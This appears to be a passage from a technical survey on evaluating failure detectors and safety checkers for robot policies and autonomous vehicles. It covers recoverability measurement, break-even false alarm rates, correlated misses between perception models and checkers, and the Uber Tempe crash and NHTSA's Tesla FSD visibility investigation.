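Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured what a robot could still achieve at each point in a run. They simulated 1,562 runs of tabletop tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted runs from about 10,000 of these states, several times each, for a total of 128,340 restarts.

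Each restart used one of two responses. Under "continue", the policy carried on. Under "recover", the robot paused, lowered and released any object it held, and drew back its arm before the policy resumed. The researchers added small random errors to the policy's movements so that restarts from the same state could end differently. Each restart had only the time left in the original run. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the success rate from that state was at least 50%. The last recoverable state in a run is the latest point at which an alarm could still lead to a likely success.

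The policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs on altered versions of the tasks. Continuing was likely to succeed at some point in 14 of these runs, and recovery in 33. In 32 runs, neither was likely to succeed at any point. When recovery could help, the last opportunity typically came at step 64 of 220. For another policy, π0.5, continuing and recovery were each likely to succeed at some point in 25 of 55 failures. For a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, continuing was likely to succeed at some point in 51 of 87 failures, and recovery in 41. As in the vehicle tests, the value of an alarm depended on both the controller and the response.

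When the robot simply continued, every detector raised more than half of its alarms late, meaning after the last recoverable state. This counts only failures that had such a state. Random alarms for OpenVLA-OFT were also late about 73% of the time, so these results alone don't show that the detectors timed their alarms badly. *PREFAIL* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks don't mark the last moment at which intervention still helps, so an evaluator usually needs new tests to check whether alarms came in time.

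### The break-even false alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, reset the scene and start again. If the run was going to fail, this saves the time the robot would have spent failing. If the run was going to succeed, it wastes a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues express all costs in resets and calculate the false alarm rate at which the savings and losses are equal:

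f* = p/(1 − p) × d·c·(T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C)

Δ = 1 + c·(t_fa − T_s)

f* is a share of the runs that would have succeeded. Stopping at alarms is better than never intervening only if the actual false alarm rate is lower than f*. The table's example is an arm that takes five minutes to reset.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of runs that fail without intervention | 0.10 |
| d | share of these failures that trigger an alarm | 0.90 |
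| c | cost of one second of operation, in resets | 1/300 |
| T_f | average length of a failed run | 60 s |
| t_d | average time of the alarm in a failed run | 20 s |
| t_fa | average time of a false alarm | 15 s |
| T_s | average length the falsely stopped runs would have had | 30 s |
| C | average cost of completing the task without ever intervening | 0.233 |
| Δ | cost of a reset, minus the cost of the running time that a false alarm cuts off | 0.95 |

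The value of C follows from the others. If successful runs average 30 seconds, a success costs 0.1 resets, while a failure costs 0.2 plus a reset and a fresh start. So C = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.2 + 1 + C), which gives 0.233. The break-even rate is then

f* = (0.1/0.9) × (0.9 × 40/300) / (0.95 + 0.233) = 0.011

or 1.1%. In 1,000 runs, the detector catches 90 failures and saves 40 seconds on each, an hour in total. Each false alarm costs 1.18 resets, or nearly six minutes, so ten false alarms in the 900 good runs use up the whole saving. At a false alarm rate of 5%, there would be 45 of them, costing almost four and a half hours. A conformal threshold that guaranteed 1.1% would need about 90 successful calibration runs.

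### Detectors that passed the usual tests and raised costs

For their own calculation, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed that a typical successful run uses a tenth of the resources of a reset. They first considered an ideal detector that recognises every failure at the first step. Acting on even this detector's alarms would help only if its false alarm rate stayed below a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms occur. The table compares this limit with the results of a real detector that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for some time.

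| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail without intervention | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures the real detector caught | 88% | 52% |
| Break-even false alarm rate, ideal detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Break-even false alarm rate, real detector | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false alarm rate, real detector | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Stopping OpenVLA-OFT at the detector's alarms raised the number of resets per completed task by 0.08, or 28%, even though about two in three alarms were correct. That share would be excellent for a detector in an autonomous vehicle. The threshold was set to give a 5% false alarm rate on separate data. A SAFE-style detector with its threshold set the same way did much worse, with false alarms in 26.5% of the successful test runs.

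Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues judged detectors by five standard measures of detection and timing, including three versions of AUROC. Across 15 combinations of detector and test set, detectors passed 61 of the 75 resulting checks. However, none of the 15 combinations showed a benefit from acting on the alarms over never intervening.

One reason is that every failed run in the study lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, while successful runs ended sooner, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1. When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the detector in the table fell from 0.979 to 0.637. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every OpenVLA-OFT run still unfinished at step 168 added only 0.004 resets to the cost of a task.

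Choosing the threshold to minimise loss, measured in resets, didn't solve the problem. In five of eight set-ups, the threshold chosen this way produced no alarms on the test runs. Using the recovery script instead of a full reset reduced the extra loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but produced no clear saving with the two full-strength policies. Alarms were more useful when failures were common. With a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, stopping at the SAFE-style detector's alarms saved 0.04 resets per task.

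### Recoveries that raise the success rate

A cheaper response can make alarms worthwhile. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, move the arm back along its recent path after an alarm and let the same policy try again. If a share F of runs would fail and a share S would succeed, and the response rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS. (This c is unrelated to the cost per second above.)

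On long simulated tasks, the method reduced failures by 19% to 48% across three policies. For one policy, success rose from 61.0% to 68.4%. On shorter tasks, where the policies already did well, the effect was mostly close to zero. In one group of tasks, the unassisted policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs, so causing failures in 1% of the runs that would have succeeded would outweigh preventing every original failure.

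Catching more failures could make the result worse. Lowering the alarm threshold for π0.5 raised the share of failures caught from 80% to 96%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 2.0% to 6.1%. With one version of the retreat and the lower threshold, the success rate on long tasks was 1.9 percentage points lower than without alarms. These tests were all simulated, but *Rewind-IL* (2026), which also returns the robot to an earlier state, reports gains of 5 to 20 percentage points on real robots.

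Shen and colleagues let a vision-language model supervise a robot policy and compared the same 200 simulated scenes with and without it, as in the paired vehicle tests. The policy alone succeeded in 115 scenes. With the supervisor, it kept 104 of these successes, lost 11 and gained 37 new ones, for a total of 141. In ten of the 37 gains, the supervisor only watched and did not intervene. A control that repeated the original instruction at fixed intervals, with no supervisor, also succeeded in nine of those ten. Without those ten, the remaining 27 gains still outnumber the 11 losses. Nine of the 11 losses occurred when the supervisor used its strongest intervention, taking direct control of the arm.

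### Adding the cost of damage and injury

The break-even rates in *RESCUE* depend on a cost model that the researchers chose rather than measured in real use. When they varied the cost of a typical successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, stopping at the real detector's alarms for OpenVLA-OFT raised costs every time. But failures in these simulations only waste time, and don't break anything or hurt anyone.

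Even occasional damage can raise the acceptable false alarm rate considerably. If one failure in 20 in the five-minute-reset example does damage equivalent to 40 resets, and a timely alarm prevents it, each caught failure saves the equivalent of another 2 resets on average. The break-even false alarm rate then rises from 1.1% to about 15%. An injury would be far worse than a broken part, so a much higher rate could be acceptable near people, provided that stopping is safe and the alarm comes before contact.

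That last condition is hard for these detectors to meet. The average delay in the surgical study was about one second, in which time an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre. Protecting people nearby therefore still requires safety-rated scanners or similar devices, which respond to a person's presence whether or not the task has gone wrong.

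## Testing for shared blind spots, and retesting after each update

A checker that misses only 1% of all hazards may still be of little use, because the perception model detects the great majority of hazards without help. Safety depends on how often the checker misses the hazards that the model has missed, and that rate can be much higher than 1%.

### Multiplying the two miss rates

Suppose a perception model misses 1 in 10,000 hazards and a checker misses 1 in 100. If they failed independently, both would miss the same hazard once in a million, because 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000. The general rule is

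P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(checker misses, given that the model has missed)

and the last term can be far from the checker's average. If the checker misses 30% of the hazards that the model misses, both fail on 30 hazards in a million, which is 30 times the rate under independence. The checker's average gives no hint of this. In a million hazards it misses 10,000, and the total is the same whether 1 or 30 of them are among the model's 100 misses.

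The model and the checker don't need a common component to fail together. It is enough that both find the same situations difficult. In this invented example, 1% of hazards occur in dense fog:

| | Share of hazards | Model misses | Checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 1% | 0.9% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Other conditions | 99% | 0.001% | 0.7% | 0.000007% |
| All hazards | 100% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.003% |

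Within each row, the two fail independently, but fog alone makes double misses 30 times as common as you would expect from the overall averages. A real pair may also share training data, a dirty windscreen or a faulty clock, which would make double misses even more common.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence used ordinary programs produced by N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote on the results. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

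For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

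Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that. Program 8 failed 323 times, and program 20, written at the other university, failed in every one of those cases, although it was right 99.9% of the time overall. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, about ten times as many as program 20. But it gave the right result in 287 of the 323 cases, so it would have been a far better backup for program 8 than program 20.

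About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small problem. They conclude that the gain from extra versions may be smaller than expected if the versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

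### Coverage depends on the model as well as the checker

Checkers have attracted less controversy than N-version programming. A checker is usually simpler than the main system and does a different job, so engineers expect it to make different mistakes. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, show that this expectation doesn't justify multiplying the rates. For each situation x, they define θ(x) as the probability that the main system fails and C(x) as the probability that the checker flags such a failure. Averaged over all situations,

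P(undetected failure) = P(failure) × (1 − average C) − Cov(θ, C)

The covariance is negative if the checker tends to do worse where the main system fails more often, and subtracting a negative number raises the result. In the fog example, the product contributes about 1 undetected failure per million hazards and the covariance about 29. The covariance can also be positive, as with a lidar checker that works well in the dark, where a camera model struggles. Fewer failures would then go undetected than the product suggests. The evaluator usually doesn't know the sign, so they can't safely treat the product as an upper or lower limit.

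A coverage figure therefore describes a checker paired with a particular model, so a supplier can't measure it with one model and quote it for another. This also means that improving the model can make the vehicle less safe. Suppose an update removes 50 errors that the checker always caught and introduces 10 that it never catches. The model then makes 40 fewer errors, but 10 more get past the checker. Only an update that corrects errors without introducing new ones is certain not to make the combination worse.

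Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, offer a way around the problem for a checker so simple that it may contain no faults. The evaluator multiplies the main system's failure rate by the probability that the checker is imperfect, instead of by the checker's failure rate, to get a conservative estimate of how often both fail. The lidar slope routine in *Perception Simplex* is simple enough to be a candidate. But "perfect" here means that the checker always meets its specification. A perfect routine can still miss low or fast-moving obstacles that its specification leaves out, and the perception model may miss them too.

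### How often sensors and vision models miss the same things

A lidar checker for a camera model is a common choice because the two sensors work so differently. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes recordings and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. Their results give the following miss rates:

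| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

Within 10 metres, the lidar detector missed 28% of the objects that the camera detector had missed, but only 13% of those the camera had found. The lidar was still a useful check, since it found the other 72% of the objects the camera had missed. But multiplying the two detectors' overall miss rates would have underestimated the number of objects that both missed by almost half.

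These rates include non-hazardous errors, because the study counted all labelled objects, including many that posed no danger to the car, and treated an object as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately. The study also had no information on light or weather for individual objects, so it can't show how much fog or glare would add to the rates.

How often the lidar caught the camera's misses also depended on the kind of object. Of the objects the camera missed, the lidar found 46% of the cars, 36% of the pedestrians and 27% of the traffic cones. If retraining helped the camera model find more cars but no more cones, cones would make up a larger share of its remaining misses. The lidar would then probably find a smaller share of those misses overall, even though the lidar hadn't changed.

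Two models that use the same sensor may be more likely to make the same errors if they are also the same type of model. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same 2,000 small pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type common in vision, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other kinds of model. The classifiers were small and weren't optimized for accuracy, so the study gives modest support for choosing a checker of a different type from the model it checks.

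*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often agreed on a wrong answer when they came from the same developer, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. If the accuracy finding also held for perception, which the study didn't test, upgrading both the model and its checker would reduce the number of errors but increase the proportion they share.

The same concern applies to a vision-language model used as a checker. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes images on which three separately trained models confidently gave the same wrong answer, such as that an object in the picture was absent. The researchers chose these images from those that all three models got wrong, so the examples show that shared errors exist but not how common they are.

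### Searching for shared failures

A large shared blind spot can be found with few test cases. The evaluator collects hazards that the current perception model has missed and runs the checker on them. If the checker's miss rate on these hazards were 1%, the same as its average, the chance of it missing two or more out of 20 would be less than 2%. If the rate were 30%, the chance would be 99%. Twenty varied cases are enough to expose the dependence in the first example, but far too few to show that a checker has no such dependence.

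Evaluators can also create conditions that might affect both components. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, released software with 94 routines that add faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. The faults come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination of these, and they found that earlier researchers had paid little attention to combinations. Testing one sensor at a time would leave out faults that affect several sensors together, so to find shared blind spots, the evaluator should apply one cause to all the sensors at once, such as fog that affects both the camera and the lidar, or a timing fault that shifts both recordings.

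Such tests can reveal a weakness, but Popov and Strigini warn against using artificial faults to estimate coverage. They accept the method for radiation damage to computers, because a stronger dose of the same radiation produces the same faults sooner. Artificial design faults, however, may differ from real ones, so a checker may catch every artificial fault and none of the real ones. The method may even rank two products in the wrong order.

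### A better driver with a less effective checker

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated what happens when a system keeps learning but the checker monitoring it stays the same. A single neural network drove a car through a city, handling every step from perception to control. The checker, which had no learned parts, tracked obstacles over two successive lidar scans and braked if one ahead was too close given how fast the car was approaching it. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5.

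The researchers combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random seeds into 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network drove every scenario without the checker until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the drives with the checker and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so an early false alarm couldn't prevent the crash by delaying the car.

C5 was the safest version without the checker, and C2 was the next safest. The table compares them.

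| Traffic | Crashes per 100 km without the checker, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per 100 km with the checker, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 → 29 | 76% → 57% | 12.0 → 12.5 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 48 → 32 | 73% → 54% | 13.0 → 14.7 |
| Twice the vehicles | 69 → 51 | 75% → 60% | 17.3 → 20.4 |
| Twice as many of both | 74 → 55 | 74% → 60% | 19.2 → 22.0 |

In traffic with twice as many vehicles, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when neither used the checker, but 18% more often when both did. An evaluator who had measured coverage with C2 and assumed it was the same for C5 would have predicted an average of 10.7 crashes per 100 km across the four traffic levels. The actual average was 17.4.

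Terrosi and colleagues explain that the network learned to handle situations in which the checker used to intervene, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the checker. This explains the fall in coverage, but it can't fully explain the extra crashes. With twice the vehicles, the checker prevented about 52 of C2's 69 crashes and left 17. If further training had only eliminated crashes that the checker could prevent anyway, those 17 would have remained. With C5, about 20 remained, so the later network must also have caused some crashes that C2 had avoided and that the checker couldn't prevent.

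The simulated car was far from roadworthy, since even C5 crashed every two or three kilometres without the checker. The study followed a single course of training and gives no uncertainty ranges, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also left out crashes caused by false alarms, even though the false alarm rate doubled between C1 and C5 in the two settings with more vehicles. Training did help over the whole period, since C5 crashed less often than C1 at every level of traffic when both used the checker.

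The researchers present their result as proof that such a reversal can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. They argue that a safety case can't simply assume it is rare. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with a mature driving system, so the frequency of these reversals in real vehicles is unknown.

### How many trials a claim needs

A checker with a miss rate of p catches all of n independent errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives the 95% upper limit mentioned earlier for recorded data. Demonstrating 99% coverage therefore takes about 300 trials if the checker misses nothing, and over 50% more if it misses one error.

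| Coverage to demonstrate | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A trial of the checker's coverage counts only if the current perception model makes a hazardous error in it, so a thousand drives in which the model detects everything add no trials. As with recorded data, many frames of the same missed cyclist count as little more than one trial.

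In the first example, where the model misses 1 in 10,000 hazards, collecting 300 misses takes about 3 million hazards. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) estimates how often hazards occur in fast traffic on German motorways. It counts a hazard when two cars could collide within five seconds if the one in front braked moderately and the one behind accelerated. This happened about 197 times an hour, so 3 million hazards would take about 15,000 hours of driving.

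Testing the model and checker together would take just as long. To show that both miss the same hazard less than once in a million hazards, the evaluator needs to test them on 3 million hazards without this happening. Measuring coverage separately saves time only if the evaluator has a faster way to collect model misses, such as simulation, and good reason to think that those misses resemble the ones on the road.

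Even one double miss per million hazards may be too many, because a car that meets 197 hazards an hour would have nearly two in 9,100 hours. Many would end harmlessly, but according to the study, the hazards that perception overlooks may differ in kind from the ones it detects.

Testing becomes impractical at much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They also argue that experiments can't justify assuming that separate versions fail independently at such low rates.

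### What to repeat after an update

After an update, the perception model may miss different hazards, so trials based on the old version's misses no longer show how well the checker covers the new version's. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the learned component and the checker together whenever the learned component changes. If each reassessment takes 15,000 hours of driving, monthly updates would keep about 20 cars on the road day and night. A large robotaxi company has enough cars, but it would also need a reliable way to find the hazards the new model missed.

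The evaluator can start with the tests that take less work, first running the old and new models on the same labelled hazards to see which hazards only the new model misses, even if it misses fewer overall. The evaluator then has to run the checker on all of the new model's misses, with separate results for conditions such as fog and darkness and for each type of road user. If the checker uses the model's confidence scores or internal activity, retraining may shift those values, so the developer has to reset the checker's thresholds and measure false alarms on ordinary driving again.

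The next step is to do paired closed-loop runs, with and without the checker, for both the old and the new software. Comparing the new vehicle with and without the checker isn't enough. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, the checker reduced crashes for every version of the network, and only comparing the complete vehicles showed that C5 was worse than C2.

Changes to the planner, the sensors or the checker itself also require new tests. Each time Cheng and colleagues retrain their *EvoEye* checker, for example, its earlier test results may no longer apply. Coverage can change even without an update, because it depends on how often each situation occurs. A robotaxi service that expands to a foggier city therefore needs a new estimate even if it keeps the same software.

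Updating a model doesn't require repeating all of the safety work. Vardal and colleagues (2024) describe a process in which engineers analyse the change, retrain the model, recreate its monitors, repeat part of the safety assurance and update the safety case. A proof that a lidar routine detects every stationary obstacle above a certain height remains valid after the perception model changes, because it doesn't depend on the model. But the evaluator still has to find out how many of the objects the new model misses are obstacles of that kind.

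## Finding out what the checker did in real crashes

A real crash tests a checker in a situation that no test designer chose. But a crash doesn't prove that the checker failed. Someone may have switched it off, or it may have raised the alarm in time, but the fallback didn't work. These problems need different repairs, so an evaluator should ask the same five questions about every crash.

| Question | Records that can answer it |
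|---|---|
| Did the perception model fail, and how? | its object list for the last seconds, next to the camera video |
| Did the vehicle have a checker, and was it running? | software version, settings, on/off status |
| Did the checker raise an alarm? | a log of all alarms, including any that the driver never saw |
| How long before the impact? | times of the alarm and the impact on the same clock |
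| Could the fallback still have worked? | speed, distance, braking ability and, if the fallback is a driver, what the driver was doing |

How early an alarm has to come depends on the fallback. A car travelling at 90 km/h towards a stationary truck needs 45 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If automatic braking takes 0.5 seconds to start, the alarm has to come at least 57 metres from the truck, or 2.3 seconds before the impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to look up and brake needs the alarm at 82 metres, or 3.3 seconds before. An alarm 2.5 seconds before the impact would therefore be early enough for automatic braking but too late for the driver to stop. A fallback can also be timely but wrong, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

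### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used Uber's recorded data to reconstruct what the software had done.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
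|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

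The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Every time it changed her classification, it stopped using the positions it had already recorded for her, so it couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

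Classifying the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. The software didn't expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators had encountered people crossing mid-block, so the NTSB considers that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

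The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden stops, because in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars in the previous 18 months, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

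After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h.

By the time the software recognised the emergency, the car's recorded speed was 19.3 m/s and it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s². Police tests showed that the car could average 9 m/s² on that road, so it could have stopped with less than two metres to spare if it had braked fully at once. But Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s², which was not enough to stop in time.

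The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. With the limit at 5 m/s³, the car would have reached the same point at about 50 km/h even without the one-second delay. Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³ after the crash, which would have reduced that speed to about 35 km/h.

A checker that looked for inconsistent classes could have raised an alarm much earlier, because the class had already switched several times by 2.7 seconds before the impact. Braking at a moderate 3 m/s² from that point would have brought the car to the crossing point about 0.8 seconds later than it actually arrived, at about 34 km/h. Whether such a checker would have been practical depends on how often harmless objects switched classes in the same way.

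Uber relied mainly on the operator in the driver's seat to deal with emergencies. She was looking down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the camera facing the operator. The software didn't alert her when it began the one-second delay, although she was supposed to act during it.

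### The emergency brake that Uber had switched off

The Volvo had a separate checker, its own automatic emergency braking system, which used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's modifications switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving, so it wasn't running at the time of the crash. Volvo and Uber told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might misinterpret each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between two conflicting commands.

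Volvo later simulated what the system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 versions and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17, slowing down gave her time to walk out of the car's path.

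This is good evidence that an alarm at that moment could still have helped, but it doesn't mean the brake had an 85% chance of saving her. The 20 versions differed only in how she moved. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation left out the possibility that they would fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle at night.

The speeds also leave some doubt. The system's pedestrian function worked up to 69 km/h, and the car was travelling at about 70. Slowing to below 16 km/h means losing more than 54 km/h, but according to the NTSB, the system could reduce speed by at most 45 km/h for a pedestrian and 48 km/h for a cyclist. The car was already slowing for a planned turn, which may account for part of the difference.

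A physical test partly makes up for the use of simulated sensors. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the standard car might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and that switching off the emergency brake without fully replacing it had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

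After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and left the Volvo system on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this result may not hold at the 72 km/h it had allowed in Tempe.

Uber also simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the new software could handle a crash its developers had already studied, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could handle an unfamiliar one.

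### Tesla's visibility detector

In Tesla's case, the checker was running but apparently gave drivers too little warning. Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras to steer, accelerate and brake, and the driver has to supervise it. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver. The regulator NHTSA calls this the degradation detection system.

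NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crash reports. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and published its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. By then it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

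Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. The detector either didn't respond to them or alerted the driver too late to react. In each crash, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many of these crashes there were or how they overlap with the nine. It also doesn't separate crashes with no alert from those with a late one, although the two point to different faults. A detector that never responds to low sun may need new training data or a lower threshold, while one that responds too late may be averaging over too many frames.

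Tesla began work on an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it filed its report on a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, since an earlier alert might have come while the driver was looking away, or might only have reduced the speed of the impact. Tesla's analysis gives no reason to expect any benefit in the other six.

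Three out of nine also isn't an estimate of the new detector's coverage. All nine crashes happened with the old detector, so they leave out any crashes it prevented and can't show whether the new version fails in situations the old one handled. Even if the nine were a random sample of relevant crashes, the true share that the update could affect might be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

NHTSA's summary for the new stage describes concerns about the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated", although the agency didn't yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The new stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

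The number of crashes may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A company can't use its crash count to show that its fog detector works if it can't reliably identify crashes in fog.

### The intervals the regulator asked for

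On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several break the time before a crash into intervals, which would show at what point a warning came too late.

| From | To | What a long or short interval would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Poor visibility begins | The system recognises it | If long, detection is too slow |
| The system recognises it | It decides whether to stay engaged | If long, the decision takes too much time |
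| First detection | Alert to the driver | If long, the software holds back the warning |
| Alert | FSD disengages | If short, the driver has little time to take over |
| Last visibility alert | Crash | If short, even an attentive driver may be unable to respond |

Suppose a car at 90 km/h is 100 metres from a stopped truck when low sun blinds its cameras. The detector takes one second to recognise the glare and half a second to issue an alert, and the driver takes another 1.5 seconds to start braking. By then the car has covered 75 metres. It brakes at 7 m/s² over the last 25 metres and hits the truck at about 60 km/h. If the detector had recognised the glare half a second sooner, the impact speed would have been 36 km/h. A record showing only that the detector raised an alarm before the crash would be the same in both cases.

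For each crash, NHTSA also asks for the software version, the speed at impact, data logs, video and a picture of the car's planned path. It asks which alerts occurred and whether they were visual, both visual and audible, or hidden from the driver. A hidden alert would show that the detector had worked but that its result never reached the driver, who was supposed to act on it.

The requests cover any crash in which FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before the crash began. This window matters for judging a checker that relies on a human to take over. If FSD gave an alert and disengaged two seconds before an impact, the late handover might have caused the crash, but a count of only those crashes with FSD still engaged would leave it out.

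NHTSA also asks for the detector's true and false positives and negatives on test data, its alarm threshold, and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in the training and test data. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the detector miss more real cases. A developer under pressure to reduce needless braking might raise the alarm threshold. NHTSA was also investigating unexpected braking by Teslas until it closed that inquiry in July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

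In 2024, Tesla also changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A driver who is looking out of the side window may hear a chime but miss a silent yellow message. The detector would score the same on recorded data with either alert, but how much it improves safety on the road could be very different.

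### Tesla's position

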